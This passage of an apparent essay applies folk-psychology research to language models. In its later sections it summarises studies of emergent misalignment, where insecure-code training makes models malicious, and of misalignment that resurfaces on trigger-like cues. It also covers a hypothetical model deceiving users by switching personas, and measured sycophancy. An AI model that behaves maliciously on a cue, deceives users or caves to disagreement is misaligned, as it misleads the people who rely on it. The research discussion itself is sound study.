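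Participants who had seen the companion video rated language models higher on emotional capacities (2.15, compared with 1.62 in the other groups) and cognitive ones (5.00, compared with 4.47). The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so participants had drawn conclusions beyond what they had heard, much as people do when they learn that someone is a lawyer. Hardly anyone thought that language models could have bodily states such as being tired, whichever video they had seen.

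However, people trusted language models' answers least after the companion video (4.31) and most after the tool video (4.77). One possible interpretation, based on the stereotype content model, is that a companion sounds warm while a tool sounds competent, and someone looking for facts has more use for competence. Chen and colleagues did not measure warmth or competence, so their result doesn't establish this.

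Stone also gave people news stories that described language models with either humanlike or computational metaphors, and found no effect. A few metaphors may be too weak to change what people think, whereas a whole video about companionship is easy to notice.

### The category and the chatbot's own record

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 604 people eight difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For instance, one answer included both the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and the claim that diving there is completely banned. The researchers recorded how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. Someone who adopts Theta's answer is relying on it being right, though this isn't quite the same as predicting what Theta will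 do.

Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. The videos made almost no difference to overall agreement, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. So the companion video changed what people thought about the minds of language models without noticeably changing how they used the answers. This fits the pluralists' view that people often don't need to consider a mind, at least when they are checking facts.

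The category did affect how people responded to the contradictions. People who had seen the machine video agreed with 87% of the consistent answers but only 57% of the contradictory ones. They still responded to what Theta had written, but they gave its mistakes more weight, perhaps because knowing how the text comes about made them less inclined to assume that Theta had meant something sensible.

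Some participants rated the capacities of language models before they worked with Theta's answers, and others afterward. The average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.8 before and 5.4 after among those who had seen the companion video, and 5.3 before and 4.8 after among those who had seen the tool video. Across all four groups together, the ratings before and after did not differ reliably. The questions were about language models in general, so where Theta's record did affect the ratings, it changed people's opinion of language models and not only of Theta.

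It would be unfair to think less of all garbage men after meeting one who is bad at quizzes. Generalizing from one chatbot to another can be more reasonable, since many chatbots run on the same few models. Two people who use the same model are using copies of one system, so one person's experience is good evidence about what the other can expect, but much weaker evidence about another company's model.

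The category "machine" can also mislead people, because language models lack some traits that people associate with machines. A pocket calculator gives the same answer every time and never contradicts itself. Someone who expects the same consistency from a chatbot may see no reason to read to the end of an answer like the one about Port Royal.

People's opinions about machines as a category may not reflect changes in the machines themselves. Language models became more capable between November 2024 and August 2025, but the average rating of their cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between the two experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rating may have fallen because people became more familiar with the technology. They also recruited the two groups by slightly different criteria, which could account for some of the change.

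A chatbot's own record is usually a better guide to its behavior than its category. Suppose a user thinks that chatbots get long multiplication right half the time, and gives this opinion as much weight as ten observed answers. If her chatbot then gets 38 out of 40 right, she should expect it to be right about 86% of the time, because (5 + 38) / 50 = 0.86. But the company may replace the model and keep the name. The 40 answers are then evidence about the old model, and she is again predicting from a category, this time the company's models. If she treats the chatbot's traits as fixed, as people tend to do with social groups, she won't think to check its multiplication again.

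## Whether beliefs and desires are kept for surprising behavior

People can predict behavior from a role, a category or someone's record. One claim, which draws on work by Maibom and Andrews, is that they consider what the person believes and wants only when such a prediction fails and they have to make sense of what happened instead. This claim would be false if people also considered beliefs and desires when behavior is routine.

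Andrews and colleagues describe a view on which attributing beliefs and desires is a specialized strategy for unusual circumstances. In Maibom's example, a customer doesn't need to consider her waiter's mind while he takes orders and brings soup, but she might if he sat down at her table and started eating her food.

Andrews also distinguishes predicting behavior from explaining it. Theory theorists and simulation theorists often treated these as interchangeable, since the belief and desire that let a neighbor predict the umbrella also explain it afterward. Andrews thinks a prediction should be accurate, while a good explanation answers a why-question in a way that satisfies whoever asked, an idea she takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. She says people who want an explanation are in a "curiosity state". If she is right, people could predict behavior from roles and habits and use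 beliefs to explain it.

In her book, Andrews describes two-year-old Alexandra, who sees a fallen child in the park and asks why the child is crying. When her mother asks what she thinks, Alexandra answers, "Because she wants her mommy." Andrews thinks this is probably a poor explanation, but it may be enough for a two-year-old. Her Sherlock Holmes example fits less well. Holmes wants to know why the respectable Neville St. Clair, who doesn't take opium, was at the window of an opium den. Only a true answer will satisfy Holmes, and it would also help him find St. Clair.

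Andrews's distinction doesn't imply that explanations will mention beliefs. If a waiter eats a customer's soup, "He's drunk" might satisfy the customer as an explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether people look for beliefs when behavior surprises them.

### Garbage men who deliver trash

Korman (2017), in *Puzzles of Human Behavior*, cites earlier research showing that people are most likely to ask why someone did something when the behavior is unexpected. There were reasons to expect that they would then explain the behavior by citing traits. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe had suggested that people cite beliefs and desires for ordinary acts because familiar scripts and norms make it easy to do so. If so, they should cite traits, habits and upbringing instead when an act breaks the script. Older theories in social psychology also predicted that people would cite traits,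 because an unusual act seems to reveal more about the individual.

Korman and Malle tested this in four experiments. They asked people to imagine a world in which a strange sentence was true and add whatever would make sense of it. In one sentence, garbage men dropped off bags of trash at the end of each driveway. In another, vacationers took 600 cases of beer to the beach. The third experiment paired ordinary acts with strange reasons, as when a man goes to a toy store to get watermelons. The fourth used strange background causes, as when a journalist photographs a crime scene because he always puts the photos on his nightstand.

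The researchers counted two kinds of explanation. Reasons are the beliefs and desires that led the person to act, and background causes are whatever lay behind those reasons, such as a job, a culture or a trait. The table gives the average number of each per act, with averages for ordinary acts in earlier studies in parentheses. The last column counts traits only for acts that people explained by background causes.

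| Experiment | People | Reasons | Background causes | Traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strange acts, online workers | 70 | 0.89 (0.98) | 0.36 (0.71) | 0.08 (0.50) |
| Strange acts, local residents | 54 | 1.06 (0.98) | 0.39 (0.71) | 0.16 (0.50) |
| Strange reasons, spoken answers | 41 | 1.59 (1.44) | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.38 (0.31) |
| Strange background causes, online workers | 100 | 0.97 (0.98) | 0.46 (0.71) | 0.15 (0.50) |

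Across the four experiments, people gave about as many reasons for strange acts as for ordinary ones (average *d* = 0.03). Traits made up only 7.5% of all explanations. In two related studies, other people judged that reasons improved their understanding more than background causes did.

These results partly support the claim. People do look for beliefs and desires when an act is odd, but people who had to explain ordinary acts cited just as many. Surprise may therefore affect how often people ask why someone acted, but not what kind of explanation they give.

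The experiments have some weaknesses. Korman and Malle compared their participants with people in earlier studies instead of randomly assigning people to strange or ordinary acts. In each experiment, between 19% and 30% of the answers were unusable, for example because someone had contradicted the sentence describing the act. The participants also knew nothing else about the characters, so they could not easily explain the acts by traits. Someone who knew the garbage men might explain what they did by saying that they love practical jokes.

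One sentence was about a woman who put on flip-flops to improve her cattle-herding skills. A participant suggested that she thought comfortable shoes would make her too relaxed, whereas flip-flops would force her to watch each step. This explanation may satisfy our curiosity, but there is no fact about what the woman thought, because she doesn't exist. People can evidently produce satisfying reasons whether or not they are real. That is a problem for anyone who defends the existence of beliefs against Churchland by pointing to how well they explain behavior.

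Korman also suggests why people can often ignore beliefs in routine cases. When Joe hands a cashier five dollars for milk and eggs, an observer can understand him without considering that he knows the price. If a man brings his sick grandmother chicken soup, it hardly matters whether we say that he wants her to feel better or that he knows the soup will help. But if a man buys an expensive rug to improve his eyesight, that desire alone doesn't explain the purchase. One participant explained it by adding that he believed staring at the patterns would help.

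If people reserve belief attributions for surprising behavior, they should also notice beliefs more often, or sooner, when an act surprises them. In Malle and Holbrook's experiments, students noticed goals before beliefs and beliefs before traits, but the researchers did not vary how surprising the acts were. Baxter DiFabrizio and others in Malle's group presented a poster in 2016 on how surprise alters this order. The group's publication list at Brown University includes no later paper on the subject, so the question remains open.

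### Unexpected acts in the brain scanner

If surprise makes people think about minds, the brain regions they use for this should respond more to unexpected acts. Brass, Schmitt and colleagues (2007), in *Investigating Action Understanding*, showed 15 people videos of unusual acts, such as a woman pressing a light switch with her knee. She carried a stack of heavy folders in some videos and one light folder or nothing in others. Participants only had to spot videos that stopped early and were not asked to explain the acts.

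The superior temporal sulcus, a region that helps people interpret actions, responded more when the woman's hands were free than when the heavy folders gave her an obvious reason to use her knee. Brass and colleagues think participants were trying to work out why she used her knee, and that familiar acts in their usual setting may not require this effort. This is close to what the claim predicts. However, *Neural regions discriminating contextual information* points out that the region might respond more to unexpected acts because they attract attention or people evaluate them more closely.

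In *How unexpected events are processed in theory of mind regions*, McManus, Dungan and colleagues (2023) had 24 people read 64 short stories, predict what each character would do or think, and then learn the outcome. Several brain regions that are more active when people read about false beliefs also responded more to unexpected outcomes, including the temporoparietal junction, toward the back of the brain on each side. This effect did not clearly differ between acts and thoughts, or between predictions based on the character's past behavior and those based on past thoughts. So the extra activity may mean that people were looking for a belief to explain the surprise, or only that someone had broken a pattern. It is probably not a response to surprise in general, because an earlier study found no such effect when objects behaved unexpectedly.

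Other research suggests that an act doesn't have to be odd in itself to prompt mindreading. Kim, Theriault and Young (2024), in *Social prediction in the Theory of Mind Network*, scanned 21 people as they read about moral dilemmas. In one story, Gregory, a fishing captain, doesn't buy nets that would spare dolphins, because the cost would put his crew out of work. Readers then learn either that he sells dolphin fins on the black market or an irrelevant fact, such as that he drove to his parents' house. Other participants had rated how much the new information clashed with their impression of Gregory, how far his decision broke society's norms, and how common such decisions are. Activity in the mindreading regions was related to how much the information clashed with the impression, but not reliably to how far the decision broke norms or how common it was.

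This fits the case of St. Clair, since Holmes would not be surprised to see an opium smoker in an opium den. But the sample was small, and the information about the black market also revealed a motive, while the visit to Gregory's parents did not. Readers may have thought about his mind only because they had just read about what he wanted.

Young, Dodell-Feder and Saxe (2010) describe a rival hypothesis that attention alone can explain why the right temporoparietal junction responds in mindreading tasks. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports that apparently irrational acts increased activity in regions that control attention, but the evidence of a specifically social response was less conclusive. The effect of oddness can also disappear quickly. *Hippocampal mismatch signals are based on episodic memories and not schematic knowledge* reports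 that once participants were familiar with videos of odd acts, no region responded more to those acts than to typical ones.

### Lessons, games and surprise parties

The claim is least plausible for ordinary activities that depend on what people know. A teacher who explains fractions has to consider what her pupils already understand, even if none of them has done anything surprising. Observers also pay attention to what teachers expect. In an experiment in *You're surprised at her success?*, adults saw scenarios in which two students did equally well but only one student's result surprised the teacher. Participants thought the student who surprised the teacher was less competent when both students succeeded and more competent when both failed. A simple rule such as "surprise means low ability" would get one of the two cases wrong, but someone who considers what the teacher expected can get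 both right.

Conversation also depends on what people know, since "She got the job" makes sense only to a listener who knows who "she" is. But listeners can sometimes work out what a speaker means without thinking about anyone's mind. *Recency and rarity effects in disambiguating the focus of utterance* reports that adults and children interpret an ambiguous remark by assuming that whatever stands out to them also stands out to the speaker. If both have seen the same things, a listener who considers only what stands out to her will reach the same interpretation as one who makes that assumption. In *Common and distinct neural correlates of social interaction perception*, Miao, Jung and colleagues had 231 people rate stories moment by moment. Ratings of social interaction and of thinking about minds correlated at only 0.32, so people can apparently follow an interaction without thinking much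 about minds.

In games such as poker, players try to avoid habits that others could exploit, and they gain by guessing what an opponent expects. According to *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, strategic games activate the temporoparietal junction, as false-belief tasks do. *Neural implementation of computational mechanisms* adds that activity there reflects how far another player's cooperativeness differs from what the participant expected. This second finding is weaker evidence for mindreading, because people can form such expectations from the other player's past moves.

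Andrews thinks some deception is possible without a theory of mind. A child may simply have learned that saying "It wasn't me" prevents a scolding. But suppose some friends are planning a surprise party for Sam. Ordering a cake and sending invitations are ordinary tasks, but the friends also have to remember that Sam doesn't know about the party and that his sister does. If Sam asks one of them about her plans for Saturday, she has to think about what he would conclude from her answer.

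Beliefs are also useful for predicting mistakes. Suppose a meeting has moved from the second floor to the fourth, and Nina missed the e-mail. A colleague who realizes she still thinks it is on the second floor can predict her mistake and call her before she makes it. If he considered her beliefs only after she had done something odd, he would be too late to prevent it.

The kind of rule Andrews proposes for the false-belief task is less useful here. The rule "people go where the meeting usually is" applies equally to those who read the e-mail, so the colleague can't use it to work out whom to call. Adding a rule about who opened the e-mail has the same problem as the shortcut for Ruth's motives, since Nina might have heard the news in the elevator without opening the e-mail.

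### Keeping track of exceptions

If Spaulding is right that mindreading can go unnoticed, people might keep track of beliefs even when nothing odd happens. *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) gives some evidence for this. It describes two patients with damage to the left temporoparietal junction who took another person's belief into account only when told to say what that person thought or would do. If healthy people also considered beliefs only when asked, this would not be a deficit. But the evidence comes from only two patients, and the slower answers to questions about beliefs that Andrews cites suggest that healthy people don't always keep track of beliefs either.

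Keeping track of everything everyone believes would be a lot of work, since ten colleagues and 200 facts about the office would take 2,000 entries. But if we assume that others know what we know and note only the exceptions, Nina's missed e-mail adds just one entry. This would explain why keeping track feels so easy. It would also reduce the disagreement between the two sides, because as long as everyone knows the same things, assuming that Nina knows where the meeting is leads to the same prediction as thinking only about where it is.

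The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Surprising behavior makes people ask why, and they usually answer with beliefs and desires. But they also have reason to consider beliefs in everyday life, when someone else knows less than they do or is trying to outguess them.

If people accepted Churchland's conclusion and stopped attributing beliefs, their predictions would suffer least where life is routine and everyone has the same information. Customers would still expect to be served their soup, but Sam's friends would have trouble keeping the party secret. People would also find it harder to predict what someone will do after a surprise. Kim, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *ToM in Light of Strong and Weak Priors* that thinking about someone's mental states can lead us either to revise our impression of that person or to keep it. John, for example, can keep his impression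 of Betty if he decides that she mistook the red light for green.

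## Explaining language models by persona, role and habit

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make money quickly, and it tells her to rob a bank. She has much the same problem as John had when Betty drove through the red light. If she attributes the answer to the chatbot's persona, which is the character a language model enacts, with its traits and manner, she should expect bad advice about other things too. If someone had given the chatbot the role of a villain in a story, she should expect the advice to improve once the story ends. If a phrase in her question triggered a habit, she should expect such answers only when that phrase comes up again.

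### How developers make an assistant

Developers make an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict how a text continues from a huge collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. These texts are full of people, so the network predicts better if it tracks what each of them is like. Developers can already turn the resulting base model into a crude assistant by giving it a transcript of a user talking to an "Assistant" and letting it continue the Assistant's lines. In post-training, they adjust the network so that those lines become more helpful and accurate and less harmful.

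In an early account of language models, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compared a chatbot to an improvising actor who hasn't settled on a part. If you ask a chatbot to think of an object, try to guess it with yes-or-no questions and then give up, it will name something that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have picked one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues thought that characters work the same way. The conversation rules out some of the characters the chatbot could be playing, but several usually remain.

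They wanted to let people use words like "believes" for the character without applying them to the network. But their account was about base models, and they said it was unclear how well the account would hold after further training.

### What sort of character would write this

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, extend the idea to finished assistants. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on an answer, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question, because training will make the Assistant more like that character.

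*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a strange result from 2025 that fits this account. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code that nobody had asked for, without a warning. Afterward the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, a spread that researchers call emergent misalignment. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security, training on the same code did not make the model malicious on the standard test questions.

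Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably careless or malicious, but someone who writes them because a teacher asked for them is only being helpful. The request explains the behavior, so we don't infer carelessness or malice from it, just as we don't conclude that a graduation speaker loves gowns when the norm is to wear one.

Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that 1% of the characters who might be speaking are malicious, that a malicious one writes insecure code unasked half the time, and that the others do so by accident one time in 100. After one piece of insecure code, the chance that the speaker is malicious is (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 34%. After a second piece it is about 96%. If the user asked for the code, and every character would then supply it, the chance stays at 1%. (Marks and colleagues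 think it is too strong to say that training simply is an update of this kind.)

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, got a similar result without changing the users' requests. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for the test. The trained model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions. An instruction that resembled a successful one but didn't mention any flaws in the code had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning mattered.

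However, the same method works for behaviors that have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English and often in capitals. Their explanation is that an instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. This explanation covers both cases and doesn't require a persona in either.

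They also found a case that the persona selection model does not obviously predict. Training a model to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, made some of its other answers malicious. Few of us would expect someone with such tastes to be dangerous. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malice in the answers expressing these tastes. That may be true, but we can easily think of a suitable character once we know the result, and the account is useful for prediction only if we can name the character beforehand.

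### What a trait of a model is

To call a chatbot malicious or truthful is to say that it has a trait. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define traits by behavior alone. They start with a measure, *m*, that takes a list of inputs *c* and responses *r* and gives a score *s*:

*m*((*c*₁, *r*₁), …, (*c*ₙ, *r*ₙ)) = *s*

For truthfulness, *s* might be the percentage of questions that the model answers truthfully. A trait is a particular score, and a character is a set of such scores. A model has the trait consistently to the extent that its scores on repeated samples stay close to *s*. Ward and colleagues measure this by the average squared difference between those scores and *s*. Suppose two models both average 80% on truthfulness. One scores 78 on half the samples and 82 on the rest, so its average squared difference is 4. The other scores 60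 on half and 100 on the rest, so its average squared difference is 400, and knowing its average score won't help much in predicting the next one.

A consistent score applies only to the kind of input the researchers sampled. Ward and colleagues also distinguish traits that stay the same throughout a conversation from "reflective" ones, which mirror the model's earlier behavior in that conversation. They found that truthfulness can be either, depending on the context.

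Traits in this sense describe a model's behavior, much as the Big Five describe people's, without specifying what causes it. The persona selection model also requires a cause inside the network. If a malicious persona explains the advice to rob a bank, something in the network should correspond to that persona and help produce the advice.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers look for personas in a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to compute a persona vector for a trait by averaging the activations for answers that show the trait, then subtracting the average for answers that don't. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

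In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found such vectors for being evil, flattering users and making things up. Marks and colleagues report that instructions and training can both shift a model along the same vectors, as we would expect if both work by changing the character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the vectors for four personas appeared early in one model's pre-training and then remained stable, so post-training already had personas to select from, at least in that model.

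Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much larger set of characters. They had three models play 275 roles, with 1,200 attempts at each, and looked for the main dimension along which the activations differed. In every model, it ran from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards to consultants, reviewers and similar roles. The roles' positions along it were very similar in any two of the models (*r* > 0.92). The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from the consultant end. This dimension largely lines up with what Lu and colleagues call the Assistant axis, which is the direction from the average role toward the Assistant.

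The axis also has an effect in base models, which have had no training as assistants. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it and had them complete the sentence "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. Much of the Assistant therefore seems to come from helpful people in the training texts.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether position on the axis affects behavior. When instructed to play a harmful character, the three models gave harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time. In two of the models, the researchers then kept the activations from falling below a level typical of the Assistant. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without making the models do worse on four tests of ability.

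The study also shows why a role differs from a persona. All three models fill the role of assistant, and knowing only that is enough to predict that they will try to answer a question. But their personas differ. The traits closest to the default Assistant included "calm" and "methodical" in Google's Gemma, and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Meta's Llama.

The evidence about malice comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, using a tool that splits activations into about 2.1 million features. They then identified the ten features that most strongly controlled malicious answers. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening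 it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models less so. The feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still passed the test for malice. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious answers to 0.1%.

This is good evidence that training on bad examples can bring out characters the model learned earlier. But there may be several such characters rather than a single villain. Six of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, satire or something similar, so some of the advice to rob banks may come from a character who is joking. Strengthening different features also led to different kinds of bad behavior.

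### An assistant that answers "No"

Marks and colleagues describe a mistake that is hard to explain as the behavior of any character. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct but began its answer with "No". It then corrected itself and apologized. They suspect the model has a strong bias toward answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic.

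Such a bias looks like a habit, because the model had just produced a reason to answer "Yes" and the reason made no difference to its answer. It resembles the woman's habit of taking her umbrella off its hook even when the sky is clear.

Marks and colleagues prefer an explanation by persona. They suggest that the network represents the Assistant in two conflicting ways, as someone helpful and knowledgeable and as someone who answers "No" to simple sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. The network is then like an actor who tries to play a believable character but fails because the stage directions contradict each other.

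The habit explanation is better at predicting the first word. Someone who knows only that the Assistant is knowledgeable will expect "Yes" until she learns about the bias. Once she knows about it, describing the character as the sort who answers "No" doesn't improve her prediction. She needs both the habit and the persona to predict the whole reply. The persona is more useful after the first word, because a helpful and knowledgeable assistant who notices a mistake will correct it.

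Psychologists test for habits in animals and people by training an action that earns some outcome, such as pressing a lever for food, and then making the outcome worthless. If the action stops, it was directed at a goal, and if it continues, it was a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) discusses this test for machines as well. Something similar might work for the arithmetic question. A user could mention that she isn't asking trick questions and then ask about 3 + 5 in the same words as before. If the Assistant said "No" because it suspected a trick, it should now say "Yes", but if it answered out of habit, it should say "No" again. A "Yes" would not be conclusive, though, since the added remark might also have changed the cue that triggers the habit.

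### Malice on cue

The habit explanation also matters for the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues took models that seemed free of malice and asked them questions that resembled the training examples in some way. The table shows how often the models gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers.

| Training | Cue in the test | Without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with poison (GPT-4o) | The user is bored on a fishing trip, not a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
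| Ordinary chat with 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | An instruction to format the answer as code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples (GPT-4o) | The same instruction | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had asked for (GPT-4.1) | The user says she is preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the persona selection model's best-known success. Asking for the insecure code did not entirely stop the malice from spreading. Some of it came back when a question looked like the training examples, though in GPT-4o this effect was very small, at 0.3%. The third row suggests that the quick cure Wang and colleagues found might have looked less complete if they had tested it with questions that resembled coding tasks.

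A simple habit can't account for these results either. A habit of poisoning fish dishes wouldn't lead a model to give harmful answers to someone who is bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the models did things worse than anything in their training examples, as they would if the cue had called up a character. The "conditional personas" that Dubiński and colleagues describe resemble the narrow traits that Harman and Doris accept people can have, such as eating moderately at home but not in restaurants.

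A model can take on a character as mechanically as a person acts out of habit. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Afterward, some of the models gave their name as Hitler when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the results varied widely between training runs. An assistant that understood and followed this instruction would not have taken on the character, so the models seem to have responded to the familiar words despite the "never".

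Two papers from late 2026 try to predict how far a persona will spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) explains the spread of a learned behavior by the relationship between the default persona and the one that the training context brings out. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a trained persona shows up on questions like those in training with how often it shows up on other questions, and finds that the two rates often follow a regular relationship. If this holds up, developers could estimate how a model will behave on unfamiliar questions from how it behaves on familiar ones.

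### Characters that do not hold together

If bad training examples select a malicious character, the model should also describe itself as that character would. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad examples and asked each copy whether it was more like a well-behaved or a harmful AI system. Copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the harmful system at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, picked the well-behaved one every time. Yet when asked each test question ten times, these same copies gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

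This means we can't predict from the model's harmful answers what it will say about itself. The explanation by persona could still be right, since Mary, who failed to hold the elevator, is self-centered but doesn't think she is, and a malicious character might also lie. An early look at the activations suggests that harmful behavior and self-description depend on separate directions in the network, so training could change one and leave the other mostly unchanged.

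Training on bad examples may also damage a model's ability to play any character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before the training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Its characters became cruder and less consistent, although training on secure code caused much of the same inconsistency. The models showed no clear loss of general knowledge, so the damage seems to affect the characters in particular. Costa and Vicente think that selecting a different character is only part of what happens, because it wouldn't have had this effect.

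### What the persona may leave out

Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the persona explains. They also say the internal evidence may be biased, because features that a network keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it acquires later. Researchers would then mostly find the features that support the account.

Some behavior appears outside the Assistant's lines. In one test, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says they will give Claude a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model usually treated the two results as about equally likely. The role of assistant can't explain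 this, because the model was writing the user's words. The Assistant's preferences may have carried over to the other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, argue that a persona is only a small part of a model's wider worldview. Eight models rated the world as less good and less safe than people do on average. Telling the models to be a philosopher did not change these ratings, and telling them to be a tax accountant changed them little. But a one-sentence instruction may be too weak to produce a very different character.

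The account could also be used to excuse every failure. Marks and colleagues attribute humanlike behavior to the persona, and strange mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a network trying and failing to play the Assistant. This may well be true, but unless we can predict which mistakes a network will make, no mistake could count against the account. Defenders of the model view of folk psychology have the same problem when they say that a failed prediction was outside the model's range.

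More post-training could make the account less accurate, since it gives a network more chances to learn behavior that doesn't come from any character in its training texts. Marks and colleagues did not notice this during 2025, when post-training grew a lot, but they think it could happen.

They give an example of how a system might deceive people even though none of its characters is dishonest. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and he would truthfully deny knowing about them. A user who knew both characters well would still have to find out when the network switches between them.

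## Whether personality or attitude measures better predict language models

Someone who wants to know how a chatbot will behave can also ask it. Psychologists similarly give people questionnaires, and call the answers self-reports. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) used self-reports to compare how well a measure of broad traits and a measure of attitudes and intentions predict what language models do. It comes closest so far to testing the two directly against each other.

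The trait measure was a Big Five questionnaire, with general items like "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other measure used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, people form an intention based on how favorably they view an act (their attitude toward it), how much pressure they feel from others to do it, and how much control they think they have over it, and the intention then leads to the act. (An attitude in this sense is being for or against something, but an intention is a propositional attitude, like a desire.) Every item in this second measure names one act in one setting, for example "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.2.

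### Eleven models and four tasks

Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models these tasks:

- **Card game.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some bring rewards and others penalties.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, sees someone disagree, and answers again. The measure is how often it gives way.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and says how confident it is, then reviews each answer and states its confidence again.
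- **Implicit bias.** The model takes a written test for stereotyped associations.

For each task, the researchers wrote two policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game. A model answered items about one policy and then did the task, and the researchers scored how well its behavior fit that policy. They did not tell the model to follow the policy or to act as it had said it would. They repeated this with 27 combinations of technical settings and standing instructions, which, with two policies, gave 54 pairs of self-report and behavior for each model and task.

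When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, attitudes and intentions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 on the first three tasks. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.07. The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behavior matched across the two arrangements.

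| Task | Self-report | Link in one conversation | Link across conversations | Consistency of behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3, still had a reliably positive link across conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks.

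### A question that works like an instruction

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might do what it said it would. Training may have shaped both its answer and its behavior, in which case the two should still match in separate conversations. Or the questionnaire may influence the behavior because it is still part of the text the model is continuing.

The second reason seems to explain sycophancy. After items about judging independently, the models almost never gave way to the person who disagreed. They gave way 43% of the time after items about deferring when uncertain, and 55% of the time with no questionnaire. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions no policy, lowered the rate to 17%. A user who asks a chatbot whether it will stand up to her may therefore make it more likely to do so, but only in that conversation. Will's treatment of his son Ron as a future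 cabinetmaker had a similar effect, but it lasted.

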